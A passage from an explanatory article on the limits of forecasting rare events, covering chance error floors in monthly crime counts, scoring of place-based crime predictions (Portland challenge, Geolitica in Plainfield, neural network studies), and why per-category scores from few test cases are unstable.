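If the rate is constant, last month's count and this month's both vary by chance, so their difference has twice the variance of a single count. The expected error of a "same as last month" forecast is then about √2, or 1.4, times the floor, and a perfect model can reduce it by only 29%.

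For the city that averages four homicides a month, the lowest achievable average error is 1.6 homicides, and repeating last month's count has an expected error of 2.2. A model with an average error of 1.7 is off by more than 40% of the monthly average, but it has almost no room to improve. A model with an average error of 2.5 does worse than repeating last month's count, so chance alone doesn't explain its error.

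Such comparisons need many months of data. Over two years, a perfect forecaster's average error in this city would vary by about 0.25 homicides either way, so two years is just long enough to tell 1.6 from 2.2. A single month is very weak evidence. In the invented month from the first section, the model forecast eight homicides and four happened, an error of 100%. Even if the true average was eight, four or fewer would happen in about one month in ten.

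The Pittsburgh and Rochester results for property crime in high-crime car beats show the comparison with real data.

| Method | Pittsburgh | Rochester |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing with city-wide seasonal adjustment (best) | 18.2% | 19.1% |
| Same as last month | 20.7% | 23.5% |
| Same month last year | 26.9% | 25.4% |
| Early-sign regression, 12 months of data | 29.7% | 23.1% |

In Pittsburgh, the regression that used 12 months of early signs did much worse than repeating last month's count. Small counts cannot explain the gap, because both forecasts were tested on the same counts, so the model must be poorly suited to this task. The early-sign models did better at forecasting large changes, which a later section covers. The count from the same month last year was also a poor forecast, though police relied on it to judge their own performance.

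The best method reduced the naive error by 12% in Pittsburgh and 19% in Rochester, while a perfect forecaster would reduce it by 29% if crime rates were constant. Some of the shortfall probably comes from real changes in crime rates, which last month's count partly reflects. Cohen and Gorr call the Pittsburgh forecasts accurate enough but not very informative. The forecasts mostly predict that an unusual month will be followed by a normal one.

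### Estimating the floor when the true rate is unknown

In practice nobody knows the true rate or the amount of clustering, so the floor is an estimate. Catt (2026), in *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction*, approaches the problem through the logarithmic score. The expected score of any forecast is the sum of two parts:

- the uncertainty that remains about the outcome even if the forecaster knows its true distribution given the available information
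- a penalty for the difference between the forecast distribution and the true one

No method can reduce the uncertainty without more information. In the earlier example of a district that averages 0.5 homicides, the true distribution scored 0.93 and a Poisson forecast with mean 1 scored 1.08. The 0.93 is unavoidable, and the other 0.15 comes from using the wrong forecast. Catt calls a case "information-limited" when the data contain little that could improve on the long-run distribution, and "model-limited" when the data contain useful information that the method does not use.

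Catt's limit depends on what the forecaster knows. A detective who has heard about a planned retaliation could forecast with less error than a limit calculated from past counts. That limit therefore shows when a better model of those counts is not worth building, but not whether new data would help.

Neuroscientists face the same problem when they compare models with noisy brain recordings, and they call the best achievable score the noise ceiling. In *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) analysed four common ways of estimating this ceiling and found that existing methods underestimate it in various settings. An estimate that is too low makes a model seem to have reached its limit when it could still improve, and overestimating the unavoidable error in crime counts would do the same.

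Researchers can also misread a ceiling. *SpikeProphecy* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting how often individual neurons fire in 50-millisecond intervals, reports that its best model captures a median of 73.6% of the achievable signal. It attributes the other 26% or so to irreducible Poisson noise. But if the ceiling already excludes that noise, a better model could capture the rest. It also finds that 28% of the neurons vary less than a Poisson distribution predicts, so the formula 0.8 × √λ overestimates their unavoidable error.

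Recent comparisons suggest that advanced models gain little on sparse counts. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) tested Google's pretrained forecasting model TimesFM-3 on simulated sales of products that sell only occasionally. TimesFM-3 scored 0.694 to 0.760 on a scaled squared-error measure, compared with 0.692 to 0.744 for forecasting the average of past sales. The simulated series seem to have had little structure to find, since a method that could let the chance of a sale vary over time fitted a constant chance for 791 of 797 series.

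Huang tested models on weekly case counts of four diseases in Japan's 47 prefectures. A neural network built around the negative binomial distribution scored only 0.6% to 1.0% better than a group of three transformer models, and the difference was statistically clear for just one disease. When very different models score almost the same, they may all be close to the lowest possible error, but they may also all lack the same information, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the remaining error is unavoidable.

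### What pooling gains and loses

The most reliable way to reduce unavoidable error is to forecast a larger count. The table starts from burglary in an average Rochester car beat and assumes that crimes occur independently.

| Forecast | Average count | Floor | What the forecast no longer shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglaries in one beat in one month | 10 | 25% | |
| The same beat over three months | 30 | 15% | which month |
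| A group of about two beats | 21 | 17% | which beat |
| A precinct of about five beats | 54 | 11% | which beat |
| All serious property crime in the beat | 45 | 12% | which crime |

Real gains are usually smaller, because counts in neighbouring areas tend to rise and fall together. A Pittsburgh precinct contains seven car beats on average, so if counts varied only by chance, its error would be 2.6 times smaller than a beat's. The best MAPE was 1.9 times smaller, at 9.4% for precincts and 18.2% for beats. Part of the difference comes from comparing the top half of precincts with the top quarter of beats, but shared changes in crime probably contribute too.

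Ignoring such shared changes also makes forecasts of totals overconfident. Huang's model assumes that, given past cases, each prefecture's count is independent of the others. Its 95% prediction intervals for national totals contained the actual total in only 81% to 92% of weeks.

Pooling areas hides local events. Cohen and Gorr note that a gang dispute or the release of a single prolific offender can noticeably change the count in a small district but disappears in the total for a large one. These are the changes that police would most like to know about. Pooling months similarly hides changes within the year. A yearly forecast for the city with four homicides a month has an error floor of about 12%, but it doesn't help police decide where to send officers in July.

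One compromise is to give partial credit for near misses. Albors Zumel and colleagues found that even their neural network could not achieve both high recall and high precision in small cells, but the problem largely disappeared when they used measures that account for neighbouring cells.

Pooling crime types can hide poor forecasts of the rare ones, just as pooled scores do. In Rochester's car beats, larceny makes up 60% of serious property crime and robbery about 7%, so a good forecast of the total is mostly a good forecast of larceny.

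Cohen and Gorr also found that serious violent crime, at about five cases per beat per month, was too rare to forecast with an acceptable average error. They built a "violent crime index" instead, and its best MAPE in Rochester's high-crime car beats was 14.8%. The index excludes murder, rape, robbery and aggravated assault. In Rochester it adds up arson, criminal mischief, disorderly conduct, simple assault, and drug and weapons offences. They chose these offences because they were correlated with violent crime in the following month. The index may be a useful warning of violent crime, but the 14.8% is the error in forecasting the index, not violent crime itself.

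Forecasters can also pool data for estimation while still forecasting each area separately, which was the most successful kind of pooling in Cohen and Gorr's experiments. Five years of data include only five Julys, so a seasonal adjustment estimated from one beat is unreliable. In Pittsburgh's high-crime car beats, separate adjustments for each beat gave an error 7% higher than citywide adjustments did.

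City-wide adjustments can also miss local changes. During the holidays, larceny rose in one part of Pittsburgh and fell elsewhere, and neither change was visible in the city total. Cohen and Gorr tried to solve this by estimating the adjustments from each neighbourhood's population and land use, but this was 4% less accurate than city-wide pooling for Pittsburgh's car beats and 1% less accurate for Rochester's.

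## Crime predictions for places, scored by crime type

Cohen and Gorr forecast how many crimes a police district would record in a month. Other forecasters predict which blocks will have a crime in the next few hours or weeks. At that scale most places have no crime in most periods, so even burglary becomes a rare event. The score also has to account for how much ground a forecast covers, because flagging the whole city would catch every crime.

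### Three measures for flagged areas

The forecaster divides a city into small cells and flags those likely to have the most crime. Flaxman, Chirico and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable High-Resolution Forecasting of Sparse Spatiotemporal Events with Kernel Methods*, define three measures of the result:

- **Hit rate:** the share of all crimes that occur in flagged cells. This is recall, counted in crimes.
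- **Prediction accuracy index (PAI):** the hit rate divided by the share of the city's area that the forecast flags. Flagging cells at random gives an average PAI of 1.
- **Prediction efficiency index (PEI):** the number of crimes caught, divided by the most that any forecast could have caught by flagging the same area. It runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose a city is divided into 10,000 cells of equal size. In one week it records 1,000 street crimes and 8 burglaries, with each burglary in a different cell.

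| Forecast | Cells flagged | Crimes caught | Most possible | Hit rate | PAI | PEI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street crime, small area | 20 | 60 | 80 | 6% | 30 | 0.75 |
| Street crime, larger area | 50 | 120 | 150 | 12% | 24 | 0.80 |
| Burglary | 20 | 1 | 8 | 12.5% | 62.5 | 0.125 |

The second street-crime forecast catches twice as many crimes as the first and comes closer to the best possible result, but its PAI is lower. Crime is concentrated in a few places, so each extra cell usually adds fewer crimes than the one before. A forecaster who wants a high PAI should therefore flag as little ground as possible. Flaxman and colleagues note that the cells that maximise PEI often do not maximise PAI.

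The burglary forecast has the highest PAI and the lowest PEI in the table, and both scores depend on a single burglary. There were only eight burglaries, fewer than the number of flagged cells, so a perfect forecast would have caught them all, and PEI equals the hit rate. Each burglary caught adds 0.125 to PEI and 62.5 to PAI. By comparison, catching one more street crime would raise the street crime forecast's PEI by about 0.01.

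PEI also compares the forecast with the cells that turned out to be best, which nobody could have picked in advance. Suppose burglaries are equally likely in 1,000 of the cells and never happen in the others. A forecaster who knows this can do no better than flag any 20 of the 1,000, which gives each burglary a 2% chance of falling in a flagged cell. The average PAI would be 10, but the average PEI would be only 0.02, and both would be zero in 85% of weeks. If PEI were calculated over twelve weeks at once, its average would still be only about 0.08.

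### The Portland forecasting challenge

In 2016 the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, announced a contest to forecast crime in Portland, Oregon. It gave teams 958,499 records of calls for police service from March 2012 to February 2017. Teams had to submit their forecasts by 28 February 2017, and the institute scored them on calls received from 1 March onward.

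Teams forecast four groups of calls: burglary (including prowling), theft of auto, street crime (from disturbances to armed robbery) and all calls for service. They forecast each group over one, two, four, eight and twelve weeks. They could flag between 0.25 and 0.75 square miles of the city's 147.71, or 0.17% to 0.51%, using cells of 62,500 to 360,000 square feet. A forecast could therefore flag as few as 20 of the largest cells or as many as 334 of the smallest.

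The institute awarded separate prizes for the best PAI and the best PEI in every combination of group and window, 40 in all. A team could not win a burglary prize by forecasting all calls for service well.

Flaxman and colleagues compared the highest PEI that any competitor reached in each group. For all calls for service, it was nearly 0.9 over one week and levelled off at 0.97 over longer windows. Street crime followed a similar pattern. Theft of auto started lower and generally improved as the window lengthened, but burglary hardly improved. A single score for all calls would have been close to perfect and hidden the burglary results.

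The errors also differed in kind. In a one-month forecast of all calls, the model by Flaxman and colleagues flagged some cells that were slightly less busy than ones it left out, for example a cell with 39 calls instead of one with 44. That mistake meant capturing five fewer calls out of a large total. In a one-week burglary forecast, missing by one cell means not capturing the burglary at all.

Their team tied for first place among large organisations, with nine prizes. Seven, covering all four groups, were for PEI, which the team had chosen to maximise. The other two were for PAI on burglary over one and two weeks. The model added up smoothed maps of crime from successive past periods, weighted by how well they predicted later crime, and combined them with a flexible surface over space and time. The team tried a very large number of settings and kept those with the best average PEI on the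 same weeks of earlier years.

For one-week forecasts, 41% of the settings for theft of auto and 44% of those for burglary had a PEI of zero. The winning setting for theft of auto scored 21 standard deviations above the average setting, compared with 2.5 to 4.0 for all calls. Flaxman and colleagues take this as strong evidence that forecasters of sparse crimes need an exhaustive search. But a score that moves in large steps would produce such a lead anyway, because when many settings catch no crimes, one that catches a few will score far above the average. The best of thousands of settings will also owe part of its lead to luck.

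The results from 2017, which the team had not seen when it chose its settings, are better evidence. The full model had a higher PEI than a conventional smoothed map of past crime in 18 of 20 combinations, by an average of 0.16. The gain was largest for sparse crimes over short windows, where the conventional map often caught no burglaries or auto thefts. The conventional map did better on the two longest burglary forecasts. The search did find a real improvement, but most of it came from tuning a simple method, since removing the flexible surface from the full model lowered PEI by only 0.05 on average.

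Flaxman and colleagues leave open whether rare crimes are harder to forecast because of chance or because there are too few data to learn from. They regard the flat burglary results as a hint that the available signal is limited. That fits the example above, in which even a forecaster with perfect knowledge has a low PEI, but a shortage of useful predictors would produce the same results.

### Geolitica's predictions in Plainfield

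Geolitica, called PredPol until 2021, sold police departments software that used past crime reports to produce daily lists of places and shifts in which certain crimes were likely. The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, checked its predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000 people.

The software made 23,760 predictions from 25 February to 18 December 2018, or 80 a day. Each was for one type of crime in a box about 500 feet square during a police shift of just over 11 hours. Geolitica says patrols deter crime, so an officer's visit could make a correct prediction look wrong. The Markup therefore removed the 129 predictions where records showed a visit, which left 23,631. Plainfield is an unusually good test case because its police said they had never used the software to direct patrols.

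The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* counted a prediction as correct if someone reported a crime of the right type in the box during the shift. The boxes were 600 feet square to allow for imprecise addresses. Fewer than 100 predictions, or under half a percent, were correct. The city recorded 336 crimes of the predicted types, and the software predicted 34 of them.

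The Markup published separate figures for the two largest groups. The last three rows of the table are calculated from them.

| | Robbery and aggravated assault | Burglary |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 5,722 | 10,141 |
| Crimes reported | 139 | 116 |
| Crimes matched by a prediction | 20 | 8 |
| Share of predictions that were correct | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Share of crimes matched | 14% | 7% |
| Share of the city flagged at a given time | 1.9% | 3.4% |
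| Crimes that random boxes would match | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| PAI | 7 | 2 |

The calculation assumes that Plainfield covers about six square miles, so one 600-foot box covers 0.215% of it. The software made about 19 robbery and assault predictions a day, each lasting a little under half a day, so about nine boxes were active at any time. Nine boxes cover 1.9% of the city, so randomly placed boxes would catch about 1.9% of the 139 crimes, or 2.7. This ignores overlaps between boxes, which would make the flagged area smaller and the PAI higher.

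The Markup concluded that the software was slightly better than "blindly throwing darts at a map". That is fair for burglary, where the software had eight matches when four were expected, which would happen by luck about one time in twenty. It understates the result for robbery and assault, where 20 matches when 2.7 were expected cannot plausibly be luck.

Beating random placement is an easy test, though. Crime clusters in a few blocks in most cities, so a map of last year's robberies or an experienced officer would also beat random boxes, as The Markup itself notes. The published figures do not compare the software with such a map, which would show whether the software added anything.

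Precision was bound to be very low because the software made 80 predictions a day in a city with about one relevant crime a day. Even if every robbery and assault had fallen in a different predicted box, precision would have been only 2.4%. For burglary, the maximum was 1.1%. The actual precision of 0.6% and 0.1% therefore reflects the number of predictions as well as their quality, and a vendor could raise precision just by issuing fewer predictions.

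Low precision still matters to a police department deciding where to send officers. Only about one robbery or assault prediction in 180 was followed by a matching report, and for burglary it was roughly one in 1,000. Precision would stay low even if unreported crimes were counted. The Markup cites a Bureau of Justice Statistics finding that 41% of violent crime victims reported the crime to police. If that rate applied equally to all robberies and assaults in Plainfield, counting the unreported ones would raise precision from 0.6% to about 1.4%.

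The Markup sent its findings to Geolitica before publication, but the company did not respond. SoundThinking, which had hired Geolitica's engineers and was buying some of its intellectual property, said it had not bought the prediction model's code. The police chief of Elgin, Illinois, said Geolitica had warned her department that the software "may not be particularly effective in communities that have little crime".

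### Neural networks in New York and Chicago

Researchers have tested many neural networks on public crime records, usually predicting whether at least one crime of a given type will occur in an area. *Spatial-Temporal Meta-path Guided Explainable Crime Prediction* (Sun, Chen and Yin, 2022) compares its own model, STMEC, with eight others on this task, for each day of 2014 and 2015 in each of 71 New York City districts. Most of the other models did well on the five most frequent types, from petty larceny to grand larceny, and poorly on the rest, from drug crimes to weapon crimes.

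These districts are large, so "rare" means something different here than in Portland. The table gives the share of days in 2014 on which an average district had a report of each crime type. The last column gives the F1 from predicting that crime in every district every day, if the test days were typical of the year.

| Type | Days with a report | F1 of always predicting one |
|---|---|---|
| Petty larceny | 81% | 0.90 |
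| Grand larceny | 68% | 0.81 |
| Dangerous drugs | 46% | 0.63 |
| Burglary | 42% | 0.60 |
| Dangerous weapons | 29% | 0.45 |

Much of the drop in F1 from larceny to weapons would therefore appear even for a forecaster with no information about the city. STMEC had the best burglary results in 2014, with a recall of 0.627 and an F1 of 0.615, barely above the 0.60 from always predicting a burglary. Its advantage was clearer on drug crimes in 2015, when its F1 was 0.72, compared with 0.685 for the best rival and about 0.59 for always predicting a drug crime.

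Sun and colleagues also report averages over the crime types. For New York in 2014, they give STMEC a macro F1 of 0.816 and a micro F1 of 0.764, but the two names are almost certainly swapped, because micro F1 should be higher for a model that does better on frequent types. *Deep Learning Based Crime Prediction Models* (Utsha, Alif and colleagues, 2024) prints formulas with the same two names swapped. With the names corrected, STMEC's mean F1 over the types is 0.764. The weakest rival, a plain neural network, scores 0.707, and always predicting a crime would score about 0.705.

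Utsha and colleagues ran seven neural networks on Chicago's 2019 records of theft, criminal damage, battery and narcotics offences, and grouped the city's 77 communities by area. Larger communities generally had more crime. For AIST, the model with the best yes-or-no predictions, the score labelled macro F1 rose from 0.46 in the smallest communities to 0.61 in the largest, but the average error on counts also rose, from 0.10 to 0.42. A busy community is easier to classify because some crime is likely there on any day, but its count varies more by chance. Whether a model seems better in busy or quiet places therefore depends on which task the evaluator scores.

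### Violent and property crime in four cities

Albors Zumel and colleagues worked at a much finer scale, forecasting crime twelve hours ahead in small cells of four cities. Between 98% and 99.4% of cells had no crime in an average period. They trained and scored their network once on five crimes together, once on violent crime (assault, robbery and homicide) and once on property crime (burglary and motor vehicle theft).

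With all five crime types combined, the network's recall was above 0.65 in every city, while logistic regression and random forests, two simpler methods, stayed below 0.30. The network's precision was below 10% in every city. F1 was lower for violent crime and lower still for property crime, which had the fewest incidents.

The F1 scores do not show that the network learned less about property crime, although Albors Zumel and colleagues attribute the property-crime result to data too sparse for the network to learn the patterns properly. Recall on property crime remained high, and the decline was in precision, which falls with the base rate. For example, a model that finds 70% of the cells with crime and wrongly flags 15% of the others has a precision of 8.7% if 2% of cells have a crime, and 4.5% if 1% do.

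Precision in actual use would probably be lower than the published figures. To balance the data, the researchers cut each city into random squares of 16 by 16 cells and kept only sequences with at least two crimes in the square. A police department cannot leave out the quiet squares because it doesn't know in advance which ones they will be.

Precision rose to about 50% under a more lenient measure, which also counts a flag as correct if a crime occurred in a neighboring cell. One crime can make up to eight surrounding flags correct, so the measure rewards a model for flagging whole clusters of cells. It is reasonable for an officer who can walk to the next cell in five to eight minutes, but it is not comparable with ordinary precision.

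### Five crime types in Newark

*From Data to Action* (Tissandier and Gimenez-Santana, 2026) compares eight methods for predicting whether each 1,000-foot cell in Newark, New Jersey, would have a crime of a given type in a given month, using data from 2020 to 2023. The table gives the AUC for the simplest method, the average of the past six months, and for the best, a flexible model called an explainable boosting machine. AUC here is the chance that a method ranks a cell with a crime above one without.

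| Crime type | Cell-months with a crime | AUC, six-month average | AUC, best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle theft | 23.0% | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Aggravated assault and homicide | 9.1% | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Theft | 8.1% | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Burglary | 4.8% | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Robbery | 4.0% | 0.65 | 0.83 |

The best model ranks cells almost as well for robbery as for vehicle theft, although robbery is nearly six times rarer. AUC does not depend on the base rate, so it measures how well a model tells cells apart regardless of how rare the crime is. The six-month average is much weaker on the less common crimes. One likely reason is that many cells had no such crime in the past six months, so the average is zero for all of them and cannot rank them. Adding a smoothed map of crime in nearby cells raised the average's AUC for robbery from 0.65 to 0.81.

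A good AUC can still come with many false alarms. For aggravated assault and homicide, Tissandier and Gimenez-Santana give results at the cut-off that maximises Peirce's score and at the cut-off that flags the 10% of cell-months with the highest predicted risk.

| Method and cut-off | Recall | Precision | PAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model, first cut-off | 0.85 | 0.23 | 2.57 |
| Penalised regression with ten factors, first cut-off | 0.92 | 0.20 | 2.17 |
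| Six-month average, first cut-off | 0.60 | 0.15 | 1.62 |
| Best model, top 10% | 0.39 | 0.36 | 3.92 |
| Six-month average, top 10% | 0.19 | 0.17 | 1.90 |

At the first cut-off, the best model finds 85% of the cell-months with an assault or homicide, but it flags about a third of all cell-months to do so. Its accuracy is 73%, while never predicting an assault or homicide would be 91% accurate. Finley's tornado forecasts were likewise less accurate than never predicting a tornado.

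The same model's PAI rises from 2.57 to 3.92 when the model flags fewer cells. Tissandier and Gimenez-Santana call this the "top k trap", where k is the number of cells flagged. The cells with the highest predicted risk are the easiest to get right, so a researcher who reports only the top 1% or 5% can present a very high PAI for an ordinary model. This is a reason to compare PAI figures only when the forecasts flag the same share of the city. The PAI for the top 10% is still relevant to a department that can cover only 10% of its area.

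### Scores for homicide

Neither of these two studies scores predictions for homicide alone. Tissandier and Gimenez-Santana merge it with aggravated assault. In Albors Zumel and colleagues' data, homicide makes up 0.6% to 2.3% of violent crimes, depending on the city, and assault makes up 68% to 85%. Their violent-crime scores therefore mostly reflect how well the model predicts assault.

Forecasting homicide separately at that scale would be extremely difficult. Baltimore, one of the four cities, had about 1,600 homicides from 2019 to 2023. With roughly 1,050 cells and 3,650 half-day periods, that is about one homicide for every 2,400 combinations of cell and period. The model in the earlier example, with a recall of 70% and false alarms in 15% of the other cells, would have a precision of about 0.2%, or one correct flag in 500.

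## What a per-category table cannot show

Scoring homicide separately from assault would show whether a model can predict homicide, but one city's test set may contain only a few homicides. A score from so few cases can be far from the model's true performance, and a table with many such scores will usually include some that are alarming by chance. A per-category table also covers only labelled categories, so it can miss failures on unlabelled kinds of cases.

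### How far a score from ten cases can be wrong

Suppose a model finds seven of the ten test cases in a rare category. Its recall on those cases is 70%, but its users care about its recall on future cases in that category. A model with a true recall of only 60% would still find at least seven of ten cases 38% of the time.

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true values that are reasonably compatible with the result. A common version, the Wilson interval, includes every true recall r within 1.96 standard errors of the observed recall, where the standard error for n test cases is √(r(1 − r)/n). Suppose a model correctly identifies 7 of 10 cases, an observed recall of 0.70. If the true recall were 0.40, the standard error would be 0.155 and the observed recall would be 1.94 standard errors away, so 0.40 is just inside the interval. The highest value inside is about 0.89, so the interval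 runs from about 40% to 89%. *meval* (2025), a software toolbox for measuring models on small groups, uses this method for accuracy and recall.

| Cases found | Observed recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 10% | 2% to 40% |
| 7 of 10 | 70% | 40% to 89% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 72% to 100% |
| 70 of 100 | 70% | 60% to 78% |
| 700 of 1,000 | 70% | 67% to 73% |

It takes about 80 cases to estimate a recall near 70% to within ten points. This uncertainty comes from the size of the test set and is separate from the chance variation in monthly counts that limits even a perfect forecast.

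When a model makes no mistakes on a category, its true failure rate may still be above zero, and estimating how high it could be takes a different calculation. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − f)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−fn) when f is small. This chance falls to 5% when fn is about 3, so the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 3/n. This is called the rule of three. Thirty cases without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 10%, and showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 cases without a failure. For ten cases, the rule gives 30%, slightly above the exact answer of 26%.

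The rule also applies when a model finds no cases. Meher's sample of 2,000 terrorist incidents included at most 12 barricades, and Confli-mBERT scored zero on them. A model with a true recall of over 20% could score zero on so few cases by chance. On the full test set, which had 233 barricade labels, Confli-mBERT's F1 was 0.24.

### The worst of many categories

Suppose a table has 50 categories with ten test cases each, and the model's true recall is 80% in all of them. The chance that the model finds five or fewer of the ten cases in a given category is 3.3%, so the chance that at least one category shows a recall of 50% or less is 1 − 0.967⁵⁰, or 81%. On average, the table would have one or two such categories and about five with a recall of 100%. A reader would probably look for reasons why the model is better at some categories than others, although its true recall is the same in all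 of them.

The lowest score in a table is therefore biased downwards, and the bias grows with the number of categories. In this example the worst of the 50 would average 49%. With 100 cases per category it would average about 71%, still well below the true 80%. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) makes the same argument about image classifiers scored on their worst group, and suggests choosing models by the average of their three worst groups. The gap between the best and worst groups, which fairness audits often report, has a similar bias. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) warns that this bias can make a model look unfair when it performs equally well on every group.

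The effect matters even with hundreds of cases per group. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, studied prompts that tell a language model how to detect toxic comments. They divided the test comments into eight groups by the identity each mentions, such as a religion, with up to 400 comments per group, and scored 36 prompts by balanced accuracy on the worst group. The best prompt beat the original by 1.9 points, but if all 36 had been only as good as the original, the best would still have beaten it by an average of 2.7 points by chance.

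In a second experiment, on a language-inference task, they divided the same test examples into ten random groups. The number of prompts with a statistically significant gain fell from 17 to zero, although the examples and the model's answers were unchanged. Whether an improvement is detectable can therefore depend on how finely an evaluator divides the data.

The lowest score can also hide a real improvement. One prompt raised balanced accuracy on Amharic, originally the worst of six languages, by 6.1 points. But the score for German fell slightly, by an amount within the range of chance, and German became the worst language. The lowest score therefore rose by only 2.4 points, which was not statistically significant. Tracking the category that was worst at the start avoids this problem.

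### Rare heart conditions and plant species

Test sets with very few cases per category are common in medicine. An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity, and researchers train models to recognise dozens of conditions from it. In *Position* (2026), Berger, Prakah-Asante and colleagues reviewed 28 papers on such models. Twelve gave no confidence intervals for their main results, and ten gave no scores for individual conditions. The usual headline figure was the unweighted mean of the AUCs for all conditions.

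Berger and colleagues compared five pretrained models on public data. One task has 19 labels for the shape of the heart's waves, and the three rarest have one, three and three positive recordings in the test set. Dropping the four labels with fewer than ten positives changed the ranking of the models.

| Model | Mean AUC, all 19 labels | Mean AUC, 15 labels |
|---|---|---|
| MERL | 0.853 | 0.847 |
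| KED | 0.851 | 0.862 |
| D-BETA | 0.845 | 0.855 |

MERL falls from first to third. On one of the labels with three positives, its AUC was 0.92 and KED's was 0.59, with an interval from 0.30 to 0.94. Averaged over 19 labels, that difference adds 0.017 to MERL's lead in the mean, but its total lead was only 0.002. The three models' intervals for the mean overlap before and after the change, so the evidence doesn't support either ranking.

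Confidence intervals can also be misleading when a category has almost no cases. For the label with one positive recording, KED's AUC was 0.97 (interval 0.96 to 0.98) and MERL's was 0.76 (0.73 to 0.79). These intervals don't show how much the scores could change with a different positive patient. Berger and colleagues calculated them by bootstrapping, which means drawing new test sets at random from the original one and measuring how much the score varies. Any positive cases in the new test sets are therefore copies of the same recording. Similarly, bootstrapping ten correct cases out of ten gives an interval from 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval is 72% to 100%.

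Species recognition has even more rare categories. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ding, Fermanian and Salmon, 2025) uses two photograph datasets. Fewer than ten test photographs are available for 69% of the 1,081 plant species in Pl@ntNet-300K and 90% of the 8,142 species in iNaturalist-2018.

Conformal prediction gives the user a list of candidate labels instead of one answer, and makes the lists long enough to contain the true label at a chosen rate, such as 90%. That rate, called coverage, is an average over all photographs, so it depends mostly on common plants. On Pl@ntNet-300K, the standard method's lists averaged only 1.57 species, but for 421 of the 1,081 species they contained the right answer half the time or less. Calibrating each species separately raised coverage above half for every species, but the lists then averaged 780 species, which is useless to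 someone trying to identify a plant. Ding and colleagues propose dividing each predicted probability by the frequency of the species, which gives lists averaging 2.57 species and reduces the number of species with coverage of half or less from 421 to 180.

Chance inflates the figure of 421. A species with a true coverage of 80% and only two test photographs would fall into the low-coverage group 36% of the time. The drop from 421 to 180 is more reliable, because both methods were tested on the same photographs. Ding and colleagues found similar averages on a smaller test set with 100 photographs of each species. But that set leaves out species with too few photographs, so it can't show how the methods perform on the rarest ones.

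### Ways to get steadier scores, and what they cost

The easiest remedy is to print the number of test cases and a confidence interval beside each score. This takes up space, and in a table with many rare categories most of the intervals will be too wide to be useful, but it keeps readers from mistaking seven out of ten for a precise 70%. Two models tested on the same cases should also be compared case by case. In the earlier invented example, one model found one of ten rare cases and another found six. If the second found the first model's case and five others, all five disagreements favour it. When two equally good models disagree on five cases, all five disagreements favour the same model one time in sixteen, so even this large gap is only moderate evidence that the second model is better.

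Another option is to leave out categories with too few cases, as Berger and colleagues recommend for numerical comparisons. This makes the ranking more stable, but a model can then fail on every omitted category without falling in the ranking. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* objects that dropping small groups can further marginalise people who are already poorly represented in the data. Listing the omitted categories with their counts would at least show readers which ones nobody has measured.

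Evaluators can also combine rare categories. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026), which also concerns conformal prediction, reports the worst category only if the median category has more than 30 test cases. Otherwise it groups categories of similar frequency into bins of at least 200 cases and reports the worst bin. A bin's pooled score can hide a few categories that the model never recognises.

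A larger change is to build a test set with extra rare cases. This makes the estimate of recall more reliable, but it inflates precision. The model from the previous section that has a precision of 4.5% when 1% of cells have a crime would reach 82% if half the test cells had one. An evaluator can correct for this with the true base rate b, the recall r and the false alarm rate a:

precision = r × b / (r × b + a × (1 − b))

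Correcting precision for the base rate makes it very sensitive to small errors in the false alarm rate. Suppose a model finds 70 of 100 rare cases and raises no false alarms on 100 ordinary ones, so its precision on the balanced test set is 100%. By the rule of three, its false alarm rate could be as high as 3%. At a base rate of 1%, its precision in use could then be as low as 19%.

Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues (2026), in *AMLworld-Compact*, apply a more elaborate version to money laundering. The smaller of their two synthetic test sets has 1,015,669 transactions, of which 1,251 are illicit. Running a language model on each one would be expensive, so they kept every illicit transaction and sampled two legitimate ones for each. They included all 363 legitimate transactions that other models had found most suspicious, because those are the most likely false alarms, and drew the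 other legitimate ones at random from three levels of difficulty. Each sampled transaction then counts for as many as it represents, so one with a one-in-500 chance of selection counts 500 times.

Without weights that restore the true share of illicit transactions, flagging every transaction has a precision of 33.3% and an F1 of 50%. With them, precision is 0.123%, the same as that share. Seven language models had unweighted F1 scores of 41% to 51%, which could look like modest skill. But their weighted precision was 0.94 to 1.03 times that of flagging everything, so they showed essentially no skill. The models may still be capable of the task, because the prompts didn't clearly state which transaction to judge.

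Weighting can also make estimates unstable. Apart from the 363 suspicious ones, each sampled legitimate transaction represents about 470 others. If a model correctly flags 600 illicit transactions, a single false alarm on one of these heavily weighted transactions lowers its estimated precision from 100% to about 56%. Nitarach and colleagues report that their estimates of F1 were typically off by less than three points, compared with four to seven for simple random sampling, but that the 95% intervals were still 27 to 55 points wide on average. They tested this on two similar kinds of model, using one to choose the suspicious transactions and the other to check the estimates. The estimates would probably be less accurate for a model that makes very different mistakes.

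None of these methods creates new rare cases. If a species has only four test photographs, the only way to measure its recall well is to collect more.

### Subgroups that have no label

A category can have thousands of test cases and still contain a small group on which the model fails. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, named this problem hidden stratification. Their main example is a model that detects pneumothorax, or air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, in chest X-rays with an AUC of 0.87. A radiologist reviewed the cases it had missed and found that many showed no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition.

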